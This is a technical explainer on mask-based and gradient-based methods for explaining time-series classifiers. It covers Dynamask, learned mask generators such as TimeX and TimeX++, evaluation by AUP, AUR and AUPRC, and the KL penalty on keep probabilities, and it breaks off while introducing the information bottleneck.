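# Learned mask generators for explaining time-series classifiers

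## What it means to explain a time-series classifier with a mask

A time-series classifier assigns a sequence of measurements to one of several classes. For example, it might label a heartbeat normal or abnormal, or use an hour of sensor readings to predict whether a machine is about to fail. Many of these classifiers are deep neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it gave a particular series its label. Explanation methods address the narrower question of which measured values the output depended on. Some answer it with a mask, a table that has a 1 for each value in the explanation and a 0 for every other value. A mask generator is a second neural network that learns from many series how to produce such masks, and can then produce one for a new series in a single pass.

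### Cells, masks and saliency maps

We write the series as a table x with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per channel. A channel is one of several parallel signals, such as the signal from one sensor on a machine or one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each entry of the table, x(t,d), is a cell. The tables get large quickly. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) uses intensive-care records of 31 variables over 48 hours, which makes 1,488 cells per patient.

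The classifier F takes such a table and returns a probability for every class. Below, F(x) stands for the probability of the predicted class, the one with the highest probability on the original series. A saliency map is a table of the same shape as x that holds one score per cell, and a higher score means that the output depends more on that cell. A mask M is stricter, since each cell is either in (1) or out (0). A classifier cannot take a table with holes in it, so something has to fill the cells that the mask drops:

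masked series = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ b

Here ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell, and b holds the replacement values, which may be zeros, averages, noise or values from a generative model. Two papers on mask generators, *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), define the mask as a table of zeros and ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar also allow fractions, so a cell with mask value 0.3 can be a blend of its own value and its replacement.

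### Why time series are hard to explain

A single cell rarely means anything on its own. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, show a real heartbeat in which two samples have the same amplitude but belong to different waves. A cardiologist reads the waves, and a score for "sample 137" does not identify one. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, make the same complaint about "timestep 47", because a clinician thinks in terms of the onset of a fast heart rhythm. Crabbé and van der Schaar give a toy example from finance, a trading rule that sells just after a local maximum in the price. Identifying a maximum takes three consecutive prices, and a method that treats every cell as a separate feature discards the order that makes them a peak.

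Channels are also correlated. Ma and colleagues describe a heart attack on an ECG, where some leads show a raised segment and the opposing leads often show a matching dip. Both patterns accompany the diagnosis, so both look predictive, even if the classifier relies mainly on one. Neighbouring time steps are correlated too, and their values are often nearly equal. In *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues contrast this with text, where the step from one word to the next carries information. They add that time series tend to have many informative cells, while images have few.

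Explanations of time-series classifiers are also hard to check by eye. When a method highlights pixels in a photograph of a dog, anyone can see whether the highlights fall on the dog. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, point out that multivariate series don't allow this check, and *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) starts from the same premise, that people do not understand raw series intuitively. The check is imperfect even for photographs, because a viewer may approve a map simply for matching what a person would look at, a confirmation bias that Queen and colleagues warn about. Without it, researchers on time series have to rely on numerical scores, so their judgment of an explanation depends heavily on what those scores measure.

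### What a method needs from the classifier

Papers in this field usually call the model under study a black box, which suggests that the explainer can only submit a series and read the output probabilities. This is the lowest level of access, and it is what a customer of a commercial prediction service has. The next level adds gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each cell's value changes. Computing them requires running the model itself in software that can differentiate it. At the highest level, the explainer also has the weights and can inspect them, copy them or train them further.

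A classifier may be called a "black box" even when the method that explains it needs more than its outputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the term for their classifier, but their method, Dynamask, adjusts the mask using gradients passed back through that classifier. TimeX, by Queen and colleagues, copies the weights of the classifier's encoder (the part that turns a series into an internal vector) into a second model and trains that copy on masked series. Someone who can only send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs cannot run either method as published.

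More access to a classifier's internals can also bring in details that are unrelated to its behaviour. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that such networks should get identical explanations, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradient-based explanations have this property because a gradient depends only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards layer by layer, lack this property.

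### A pulse in channel A

Take a series with six time steps and two channels. Channel A contains a pulse of height 2 at steps 3 and 4, and channel B is noise.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The classifier computes m, the mean of the two pulse cells A3 and A4 (the values of A at steps 3 and 4), and outputs sigmoid(4(m − 1)) as the probability of the class "pulse". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here m = 2, so the output is sigmoid(4) = 0.982. We know from the formula that the output depends only on A3 and A4, so the right mask keeps exactly those two of the twelve cells.

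**Gradient methods** score a cell by the slope of the output with respect to that cell. The slope is 4 × ½ × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.035 for both A3 and A4, which is very small given how heavily the output depends on each of them. This happens because the sigmoid saturates. It is almost flat at m = 2, so a small change in the pulse hardly moves the output, although removing the pulse would make the output drop sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is exactly zero, even though that input is the only reason the function has the value 1.

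Their remedy is integrated gradients (IG). It starts from a reference series x′ that stands for "no signal", moves in a straight line to the real series, and adds up the gradient along the way:

IG(t,d) = (x(t,d) − x′(t,d)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(t,d) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the series changes gradually from the reference to the original input. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes an all-zero reference as the typical choice for time series. With that reference, the pulse in the example grows from height 0 to height 2. The slope for A3 is 0.035 at the start, rises to 0.5 halfway, where the sigmoid is steepest, and falls back to 0.035 at the end. Multiplying the average slope, 0.241, by the change in A3's value, 2, gives 0.482. A4 also gets 0.482, and the other ten cells get zero.

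The two scores add up to 0.964, which is the output for the real series (0.982) minus the output for the reference (0.018). IG scores always add up to this difference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only IG guarantees equal scores for two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values, as A3 and A4 have here. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral. A cell that pushes the output away from the predicted class gets a negative score. Jang and colleagues note that most recent methods designed for time series report only how strongly a cell matters, not the direction of its effect.

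**Perturbation methods** change the input and watch the output. The simplest is occlusion, which replaces one cell and records the difference:

occlusion(t,d) = F(x) − F(x with cell (t,d) replaced)

This perturbation method needs only the classifier's outputs, and it calls the classifier once per cell and once for the original series. If A3 is set to zero, m drops to 1 and the output drops by 0.482 to 0.5. This matches IG only because, in this example, the halfway point of the pulse falls exactly on the centre of the sigmoid. Other perturbation methods replace several neighbouring cells at once. Others replace a cell's value with the value of the same cell in another series from the batch, which Ismail and colleagues list as feature permutation.

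The scores depend on the replacement value. The table below shows the scores with each channel's average over the six steps (0.67 for A) as the replacement instead of zero. It also includes a common variant that multiplies the plain gradient by the cell's value.

| Method | A3 and A4, each | Other ten cells | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.035 | 0 | gradients |
| Gradient × value | 0.071 | 0 | gradients |
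| IG, zero reference | 0.482 | 0 | gradients |
| IG, channel-average reference | 0.387 | 0 | gradients |
| Occlusion with zero | 0.482 | 0 | outputs |
| Occlusion with channel average | 0.191 | 0 | outputs |

With the channel average, IG and occlusion give different scores. Replacing both pulse cells together lowers the output by 0.773. The two IG scores add up to that figure, but the two occlusion scores add up to only 0.381, because on this curve the second replacement lowers the output much more than the first. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that all of them depend on assumptions about what counts as absence, what to compare with, and which path to follow. It cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two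 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In the pulse example the methods agree on which cells matter, but with real classifiers the results are seldom this clear.

Occluding one cell at a time can also miss cells that matter. Suppose the classifier used the larger of A3 and A4 instead of their mean. Zeroing either cell would leave the other at 2 and the output at 0.982, so both would score zero although the prediction depends entirely on them. Masks avoid this problem because they can remove several cells at once. Twelve cells allow 4,096 masks, few enough to try them all. For the original classifier, 1,024 of them leave the output at exactly 0.982, since any mask that keeps A3 and A4 does so regardless of the other ten cells. Because so many masks preserve the output, a method must also prefer those that keep fewer cells. The smallest keeps only A3 and A4.

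The intensive-care records have 1,488 cells, so the number of possible masks has 448 digits, which is too many to try. Dynamask instead starts with 0.5 in every cell and adjusts the values by gradient descent, balancing the change in the output against the size of the mask. It repeats this optimisation for every series.

**Learned mask generators** move that work into a training phase. The idea came to time series from work on images and other data. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) observes that finding a salient region iteratively usually takes hundreds of iterations per image, and trains a masking network that does it in a single forward pass. Despite the title, the method applies to differentiable classifiers, so outputs alone do not suffice. In the time-series versions a generator g reads the series and returns one keep probability per cell:

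π = g(x), with every π(t,d) between 0 and 1, and M(t,d) = 1 with probability π(t,d)

TimeX, its successor TimeX++ (2024), and Ma and colleagues' TimePNS all have this form. Zheng and colleagues have since extended TimeX++. The table π also serves as the saliency map. A well-trained generator for the pulse classifier would return values near 1 for A3 and A4 and near 0 elsewhere.

The drawback of this speed is that a generator can be wrong about the classifier when a new series is unusual, as any network can be on unfamiliar input. IG and occlusion run the classifier on the series they explain, whereas a generator uses it during training and then predicts the table for a new series from what it learned on earlier ones.

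### Scoring a map against known cells

In the pulse example, we know which cells are informative, so we can evaluate a saliency map against them. Ismail and colleagues use two measures: precision (whether all the cells the method marks are informative) and recall (whether it marks all the informative cells). But a saliency map contains graded scores, so both measures depend on the threshold for counting a cell as marked.

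Crabbé and van der Schaar evaluate a map of scores across all thresholds. They first rescale the scores so that the lowest in the map becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, they select the cells with a score of at least τ and compute the precision and recall of that selection. AUP is the area under the curve of precision against τ, AUR is the area under the curve of recall against τ, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. All three range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

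A flawed map might give A3 a score of 1, the noise cell B3 0.8, A4 0.6, and everything else 0.

| Threshold τ | Selected cells | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | A3, B3, A4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | A3, B3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| above 0.8 | A3 | 1 | 1/2 |

AUP is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70, and AUR is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.80. AUPRC is the average of the precision at each true cell in the ranking. The precision is 1 at A3 and 2/3 at A4, so AUPRC is 0.83.

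If the scores of B3 and A4 shrink to 0.2 and 0.1 without changing their order, AUPRC stays at 0.83 because it depends only on the ranking, but AUP rises to 0.92 and AUR falls to 0.55. AUP and AUR therefore depend on how the scores are spread as well as how they are ordered. This matters when comparing a generator, whose training pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, with a gradient method, whose scores can take any size. Neither AUP nor AUR is much use alone. For example, a mask that keeps all twelve cells has a perfect AUR of 1 but an AUP of 0.17.

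The rescaling also hides differences in the size of the scores. Every method in the earlier table gives A3 and A4 the same positive score and every other cell zero, so after rescaling they all match the correct mask and score 1 on all three measures, including the plain gradient with its misleading 0.035. These measures depend on which cells stand out within one map, not on whether the size of a score accurately reflects anything about the output. The same names are also used for different calculations. Ismail and colleagues weight cells by their saliency and plot their curves against the share of total saliency masked, so an AUP from their benchmark is not directly comparable with one that follows Crabbé and van der Schaar.

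### The model or the data

Suppose channel B were an exact copy of channel A. The pulse would appear in both, so four cells would indicate the class, but the classifier would still use only two of them. Whether the explanation should include B3 and B4 depends on whether it is meant to explain the data or the classifier.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study this choice with Shapley values, which credit a feature with the average change in the model's output when its value is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features. One version fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, while the other infers them from the known ones. The researchers trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving body mass index out of the inputs. The first version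 gave body mass index no credit, while the second gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues find that each version suits a different use. In their loan example, hypothetical applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average. This lowered the predicted risk of default far more when the ranking came from the version that breaks the links between features, because it picked features the bank's model actually used. In a search among 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response, the version that keeps the links found more of the 40. The model there is only a tool for learning about biology, and spreading credit over correlated genes helps.

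As in the loan example, a mask generator for a classifier explains the model's output. Zheng and colleagues explicitly require the cells it keeps to suffice for that output, whatever the true label is. In the version of the example where B copies A, the right mask still keeps only A3 and A4, and it would have an AUR of only 0.5 on a benchmark that lists all four pulse cells as salient.

The distinction matters most when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a healthy heartbeat abnormal because of a loose electrode, the correct mask covers the electrode's artefact. A cardiologist who finds the marked stretch medically meaningless has learned something true about the classifier. But a faulty explanation method can mark the same meaningless stretch. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that distinguishes between a faulty model, a faulty explanation method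 and the side effects of altering the data.

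## Fitting a mask to each series or training a generator once

Dynamask fits a new mask to each series, while a mask generator is trained once and then produces masks for new series. Some methods train networks for part of the job but still have to fit something new to each series.

### How Dynamask fits a mask

Each optimisation step runs the classifier on the masked series, compares the output with the output for the original series, and uses the gradient of a loss to adjust every mask value. Crabbé and van der Schaar take 1,000 such steps per mask.

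The replacement values come from the same channel at nearby times. One option averages the values from W steps before the cell to W steps after it. Another averages only the cell and the W steps before it. The third is a Gaussian blur, a weighted average that gets wider as the mask value falls from 1, which leaves the cell unchanged, to 0.

The window width is a setting of the explanation method, but it can determine whether removing a pulse changes the predicted class. In the pulse example, a two-sided window with W = 1 replaces A3 and A4 with (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33 each. Dropping both cells then lowers the output only from 0.982 to 0.79, because the averages still contain most of the pulse. With W = 2, both cells become 0.8 and the output drops to 0.31.

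The loss has three terms:

loss = change in output + λₐ × ‖sort(M) − rₐ‖² + λ_c × Σ |M(t+1,d) − M(t,d)|

The middle term controls the size of the mask. The user chooses a share a of cells to keep, and rₐ is a list of zeros followed by ones in which that share of the entries is 1. If the user keeps two of the twelve cells in the pulse example, rₐ has ten zeros and two ones. The term sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with rₐ, so the penalty depends on how many cells the mask keeps, not which ones. The penalty also pushes fractional values towards 0 and 1.

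The last term adds up the mask's jumps between neighbouring time steps. A mask that keeps A3 and A4 has one jump up and one down, for a total of 2, while one that keeps A3 and A5 has a total of 4. The penalty therefore favours unbroken stretches, which are easier to read and usually closer to how events appear in a time series.

The right value of a is rarely known in advance. Dynamask can fit a mask for each of several sizes and take the smallest one that keeps the change in output below a threshold. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objects that this takes a lot of computation because each size requires a separate optimisation. Crabbé and van der Schaar's own timings support this. Dynamask took 15.7, 20.7 and 49.8 seconds per series in three experiments that tried many sizes, and 3.58 seconds on the intensive-care records, where it used a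 single size.

### Searching with outputs alone

Dynamask needs the classifier's gradients. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li et al., 2023) uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the classifier's outputs. A candidate mask consists of strips, each covering a few consecutive time steps of one channel. The algorithm replaces the values in the strips and scores the candidate by how much the prediction changes. It therefore searches for the cells whose removal changes the prediction most, whereas Dynamask searches for cells that preserve the prediction when all other cells are removed.

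The genetic algorithm arranges one hundred candidate masks on a ten-by-ten grid. In each generation, a candidate may exchange strips with a neighbour that scores at least as well, replace one strip with a random new one, or shift a strip along the time axis. Shifting helps when a strip has the right channel and length but starts a few steps too early or too late. Lu and colleagues use 35 strips of 2 to 6 steps for an intensive-care patient, covering 149 of the 1,488 cells in the patient's series. The best score rose from 0.003 to 0.125 over 100 generations and was flat over the last ten, so the search seems to have converged, although a genetic algorithm can miss the best mask.

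With 100 candidates over 100 generations, the search runs the classifier about 10,000 times for each patient. This took 5.32 seconds per series on these records, so explaining the predictions for all 4,598 patients in the test set one after another would take almost seven hours. The search took 5.03 seconds per series on simulated astronomical data, 7.22 on hand gestures and 10.03 on household energy use. On four synthetic datasets, with 500 generations, it averaged between 19.8 and 24.3 seconds.

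Lu and colleagues also asked 254 people to rank masks from six methods by how easy they were to understand, and over 65% put CGS-Mask first. In a timed task, participants had to find the channel with the highest total score. They took 6.3 seconds and were right 85.4% of the time with a binary mask, compared with 19.2 seconds and 40.6% with tables of fractional scores. This is good evidence that people can read binary masks quickly, though a wrong mask made of neat strips would be just as easy to read.

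### Training a network for part of the job

Like Dynamask, Enguehard's ExtrMask fits a separate mask to each series, but it trains a network, NN, that takes the series x and outputs its replacement values, NN(x).

The motivation is that time series often contain patterns much longer than any local window. Take a signal with a regular spike every few seconds. One of those spikes probably doesn't matter to the classifier, but replacing it with a local average leaves an unusual gap, and the output may change because of the gap. A network that reads the whole series can put another spike there. Enguehard uses a bidirectional GRU, a recurrent network that reads the series both forwards and backwards, and trains it together with the mask:

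loss = λ₁ × Σ|M| + λ₂ × Σ|NN(x)| + change in output

Without the λ₂ term, the mask could drop every cell while the network copied the original series into the gaps. The output would not change, so an empty mask would count as a perfect explanation. The λ₂ term discourages copying by pulling the replacement values towards zero. When Enguehard reduced λ₂ from 1 to 0.1 on synthetic data, with λ₁ at 1, AUR fell from 0.75 to 0.08, which is consistent with this problem. Enguehard also considered having a network rewrite the series directly, without a mask, but rejected the idea because the network could squeeze all the information into a few cells and make the rest look unimportant.

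The network's contribution is less clear. On the intensive-care records, Enguehard also tried replacing the network's output with zeros. With the top 20% of cells removed, the cross-entropy between the new and original predictions (higher is better here) was 0.116 with zeros and 0.118 with the bidirectional network, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. A forward-only network did slightly better, at 0.122.

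Once trained, the replacement network could generate replacement values for an unseen series, though Enguehard reports no test of this. Each new series needs its own mask, because a mask is a table of free parameters fitted to one series, with no rule for computing them from that series' values.

ContraLSP, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, goes a step further. It trains a network for the replacement values and a second one, the trend network, that helps to shape the mask. For each channel, the trend network reads the values at all time steps and outputs a number τ for every cell. The final mask is

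M(t,d) = μ(t,d) × sigmoid(τ(t,d) × μ(t,d)), cut off below 0 and above 1

where μ is again a table of free numbers for one series. (During training, ContraLSP adds random noise before the cut-off.) If μ is 1 for some cell, a τ of 2 gives a mask value of 0.88 and a τ of −2 gives 0.12, so the trend network can keep the cell or almost remove it. But a sigmoid is always positive. If μ is zero or negative, the mask value is 0 whatever the trend network outputs.

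The table μ therefore determines which cells the mask can keep, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm stores a separate table for each series. Both networks could process an unseen series, but it would have no mask until an optimiser had found a new μ.

### One network for every series

A generator does away with the table of free numbers. If L is the loss that a mask receives on a series, the two approaches solve different problems:

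per-series fitting: for each series xᵢ, find the mask Mᵢ that minimises L(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

generator: find the weights θ that minimise the average of L(xᵢ, g_θ(xᵢ)) over all training series

The training loop of *TimeX++* samples a mask from the generator's keep probabilities and computes the loss on the masked series, much as in a Dynamask step, but the gradient continues past the mask values into the generator's weights. An update based on one heartbeat therefore also changes the masks for all the others. These shared weights let the generator apply what it has learned to new series, but they are also why its mask for a particular series may be worse than one fitted to that series alone. Researchers call this approach amortised because one long training run replaces many shorter ones.

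In 2018, a year after Dabkowski and Gal's masking network for images, Chen, Song and colleagues published L2X ("learning to explain"), which applied the idea to selecting features from any kind of input. Their network picks a fixed number of features for each example, and a second network learns to predict the model's output from those features alone. A more accurate prediction means the selected features are more informative. INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), removed the fixed number. Its selector network outputs a probability for each feature and is penalized for every feature it selects, so some examples can get longer explanations than others. The time-series generators adopted this form, with one probability per cell. Van der Schaar also co-wrote Dynamask, which fits a new mask to each series.

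*Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation* (2026) introduces XMA, which trains a network to reproduce explanations from other methods. XMA first runs a pool of existing explainers on each series and scores their saliency maps for faithfulness (roughly, whether the marked cells drive the output) and robustness (whether the map is stable). It then trains the network on the map with the best combined score for each series.

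Imitation alone would limit the network to what the pool can do, so XMA also trains it directly on differentiable versions of faithfulness and robustness. This allows the network to improve on the map it copies. A final step turns the scores of individual cells into contiguous segments.

### Running time

The table compares the work each method needs for one new series after any training is over. It includes integrated gradients, which trains nothing.

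| Method | Fitted to each new series | Can carry over from earlier series | Work for a new series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | whole mask | nothing | 1,000 gradient steps per mask size |
| CGS-Mask | whole mask | nothing | about 10,000 to 50,000 classifier runs |
| ExtrMask | whole mask | replacement network | a new optimisation |
| ContraLSP | table μ | replacement and trend networks | a new optimisation |
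| Integrated gradients | nothing | nothing to carry over | 20 to 300 gradient evaluations |
| Mask generator | nothing | whole generator | one pass through the generator |

The measured times come from different machines, so only large differences mean much. On intensive-care records, Dynamask took 3.58 seconds and CGS-Mask took 5.32 seconds, which Lu and colleagues describe as comparable. A single pass through a moderately sized network normally takes milliseconds. The XMA paper describes its trained explainer as hundreds of times faster than previous approaches, the most accurate of which can take minutes per case.

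Speed is a strong reason to choose a generator over a fitted mask, but a fairly weak reason to choose one over a gradient method, because the advantage there is much smaller. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient evaluations, and a graphics processor can compute many of them at once because none depends on another's result, whereas Dynamask's 1,000 steps have to run in order. TIMING, Jang and colleagues' method, builds on integrated gradients and has no generator to train either.

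Whether training a generator saves time also depends on the number of series to explain. If a generator took an hour to train, it would have to explain about 680 intensive-care patients before it saved any time over CGS-Mask. XMA also has to run its whole pool of explainers on the training series, which at one minute per series would take almost 17 hours for 1,000 series. A generator learns to explain one particular classifier, so it may be out of date if a hospital retrains that classifier on new patients, while Dynamask and integrated gradients can be applied to the new version immediately.

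Fitting a mask to each series in a large archive takes less time per series, on average, than these times suggest. ContraLSP updates the tables of many series together, and a graphics processor can fit many Dynamask masks in parallel. This does not shorten a doctor's wait for the explanation of one new heartbeat, because the optimisation steps for that heartbeat still have to run one after another.

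### The error from sharing one network

For any series x, we can compare the generator's loss with the lowest loss that any mask could achieve:

gap(x) = L(x, g_θ(x)) − min over all masks M of L(x, M)

The gap cannot be negative, and it can be large for some series even when the average loss is low. Suppose a classifier relies on two cells of channel A in 90% of series and on two cells of channel B in the other 10%. Let the loss be 0.2 for each cell kept, plus 1 if the mask drops the cells the classifier relies on. A mask fitted to each series keeps the right pair and has a loss of 0.4.

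A generator that cannot distinguish the two kinds of series has to give them all the same mask. If the mask keeps both pairs, the loss is 0.8. If it keeps only the pair in channel A, the loss is 0.4 for most series and 1.4 for the rest, an average of 0.5. Training will therefore favour the second mask. Its average loss is only 0.1 above the ideal, but one series in ten gets a completely wrong explanation. In a hospital, the rare series might well come from the patients whose predictions most need checking.

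A more flexible generator could learn to distinguish the two kinds if the training data contained enough of the rare one. So the size of the gap depends on the network, the mix of training series, and how closely a new series resembles them.

A larger gap does not always mean a worse explanation. A fitted mask for an intensive-care patient has 1,488 free values, and optimising them can lower the loss through the classifier's odd reactions to one particular masked series. This is harder with a generator, because it is trained to produce masks that work across many series. Gradient descent on a single mask can also get stuck, so in practice a generator may even reach a lower loss than the fitted mask.

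Measurements of this error are scarce. Liu and colleagues warn that the masks of different series can interfere with one another during training, and give this as a reason for fitting part of the mask to each series. In one experiment, they split synthetic series into two groups with different salient cells. Compared with a version without groups, AUR fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for Dynamask, from 0.88 to 0.83 for ExtrMask and from 0.97 to 0.94 for ContraLSP. Dynamask had the largest drop, but interference cannot explain it because Dynamask shares nothing between series. The two groups also used different formulas for the output, which may itself have made the task harder.

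If XMA's network reproduced the chosen maps perfectly, its combined score for faithfulness and robustness would at least match that of every explainer in the pool. XMA had the highest faithfulness on seven of 11 real datasets and the highest robustness on eight. The results where it didn't rank first may reflect errors in imitation or just a trade-off between the two goals.

To estimate how far a trained generator's mask falls short of the best mask for an unseen series, one could continue to optimise the mask values directly, with the generator's own loss. The drop in the loss would give a lower bound on the gap, and any change in the kept cells would show whether the gap matters for the explanation. This takes about as long as fitting masks from scratch, but a few hundred series would be enough to show whether the generator does badly on some kinds of series. Comparing TimeX with Dynamask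 would not isolate the gap, because they use different losses and different replacement values.

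## How keep probabilities are produced and penalised

The generators in TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS turn a series into a table of keep probabilities, and all three use the same two penalties on that table in training. One pulls every probability towards a fixed rate r, and the other discourages jumps in probability between neighbouring time steps.

### From a series to a table of probabilities

Queen and colleagues build the TimeX generator as a transformer, a network in which each position in a sequence can draw on information from the others. An encoder turns the series into internal vectors, and a decoder uses them to compute one number per cell. A sigmoid converts each number into the keep probability π(t,d). In the pulse example, the probability for A3 can therefore depend on all twelve cells. The generator's only input is the series, so it has to infer the predicted class from the series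 if the mask should depend on that class.

These networks are small. The TimeX encoder is the same size as the encoder of the classifier it explains, which had one or two layers and 16 to 128 hidden units in these experiments, and the decoder has two layers. TimeX++ keeps this structure, and training took 3 to 15 minutes per cross-validation fold on one graphics processor. TimePNS also outputs one probability per cell, but in a second training stage its generator receives extra information about which parts of the series are necessary for the prediction.

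During training, each keep probability acts as the bias of a coin, or Bernoulli variable, that decides whether the mask keeps the cell. The coins are independent, so the probability of a whole mask is a product over cells:

P(M | x) = ∏ π(t,d)^M(t,d) × (1 − π(t,d))^(1 − M(t,d))

Queen and colleagues argue that π can also serve as the saliency map because a low value means the mask seldom includes the cell. The meaning of a particular value depends on the penalties.

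### What independent coins cannot express

A single network reads the whole series and produces all the keep probabilities, so it can raise those for A3 and A4 together. But once the table of probabilities is fixed, keeping A3 in a particular mask does not change the chance of keeping A4.

One variant of the pulse classifier uses the larger of A3 and A4. Either cell alone preserves the prediction, so there are two equally good smallest masks. Independent keep probabilities cannot express "one of the two". If both are 0.5, the mask keeps exactly one of the cells half the time, both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. The generator can avoid keeping neither by choosing one cell arbitrarily or by keeping both, but neither resulting table of probabilities shows that the cells are interchangeable.

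Sampled masks often have holes in longer patterns, even when the table of keep probabilities is perfectly smooth. In SeqComb-UV, one of Queen and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the informative stretches are 10 to 20 steps long. If every cell has a keep probability of 0.9, a ten-step stretch survives intact in only 35% of masks, and a twenty-step stretch in 12%.

### The penalty that pulls towards r

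All three methods compare each cell's coin with a reference coin that lands on "keep" with probability r. The user chooses r, and it is the same for every cell. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that is zero only when they match:

KL(π, r) = π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r))

The penalty is the sum of this cost over all cells. For a single cell it comes to:

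| Keep probability π | Cost at r = 0.5 | Cost at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 1.758 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

At r = 0.5 the penalty is symmetric, so keeping a cell is penalised no more than dropping it. If a generator gives A3 and A4 a probability of 0.9 and the other ten cells 0.1, the penalty is 12 × 0.368 = 4.42, the same as for a generator that gives all twelve cells 0.9. At r = 0.1 the penalty is 3.52 for the first generator and 21.09 for the second.

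Rearranging the formula shows where the difference comes from. Write H(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π) for the entropy of the coin, which measures how uncertain its outcome is. Entropy is zero at π = 0 and π = 1, and reaches its maximum, ln 2 = 0.693, at π = 0.5. Then

KL(π, r) = −H(π) + π ln((1 − r)/r) − ln(1 − r)

The middle term penalises mask size, since the sum of π over all cells is the expected number of kept cells. At r = 0.1 the penalty is ln 9 = 2.20 per expected kept cell. At the default r = 0.5 it is zero, so the whole expression reduces to ln 2 − H(π) and does not favour small masks. The entropy term rewards keep probabilities near 0.5 at every value of r, because its sign does not change.

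This reward made sense in the work that TimeX took it from. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced GSAT, a method for graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges). GSAT randomly drops edges, and its penalty pushes every edge towards high randomness. The prediction loss counteracts the penalty only for the edges that the task needs, raising their keep probabilities towards 1. The explanation consists of the edges that stopped being random. Miao and colleagues stress that they use no sparsity constraint, so the method assumes nothing about how large the explanation should be.

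For time series, this means an irrelevant cell ends up near r rather than 0, so a value of 0.5 in a TimeX map at the default setting is best read as background.

### What a probability measures

A simplified calculation shows how the probability reflects what a cell contributes. Suppose that dropping a cell adds c to the prediction loss, that α is the weight on the KL penalty, and that each probability can take any value without affecting the others. Setting the derivative of c(1 − π) + α × KL(π, r) to zero gives

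π = sigmoid( ln(r/(1 − r)) + c/α )

So a cell that contributes nothing gets exactly r, and cells that contribute more get higher values. The calculation can be extended to a pair of cells that matter jointly, by making the value of one depend on the other's keep probability:

| What the cell contributes | π at r = 0.5 | π at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2α on its own | 0.88 | 0.45 |
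| 4α on its own | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 4α, but only if its partner is also kept | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 4α, unless its partner is kept | 0.74 | 0.48 |

For cells that act independently, changing r shifts all the scores but keeps their order. For pairs, it can change the order. At r = 0.5, two cells that the prediction needs together score higher than two interchangeable ones. At r = 0.1 they score lower, because each needed cell adds little without its partner, which is usually missing. A real generator shares its weights across cells and series, so it will not produce these exact values, but the same forces act during training.

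The scores also have no sign and, unlike integrated gradients attributions, do not add up to the change in the classifier's output. A score of 0.9 does not mean twice the effect of 0.45, and large differences in contribution almost disappear at the top of the scale. With r = 0.5, raising the contribution from 4α to 8α moves the probability only from 0.98 to 0.9997.

### The derivation in TimeX++

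*TimeX++* gives the penalty a different justification, based on the information bottleneck. This principle looks for a reduced version X′ of the input X that keeps as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about everything else:

maximise I(Y; X′) − α × I(X; X′)

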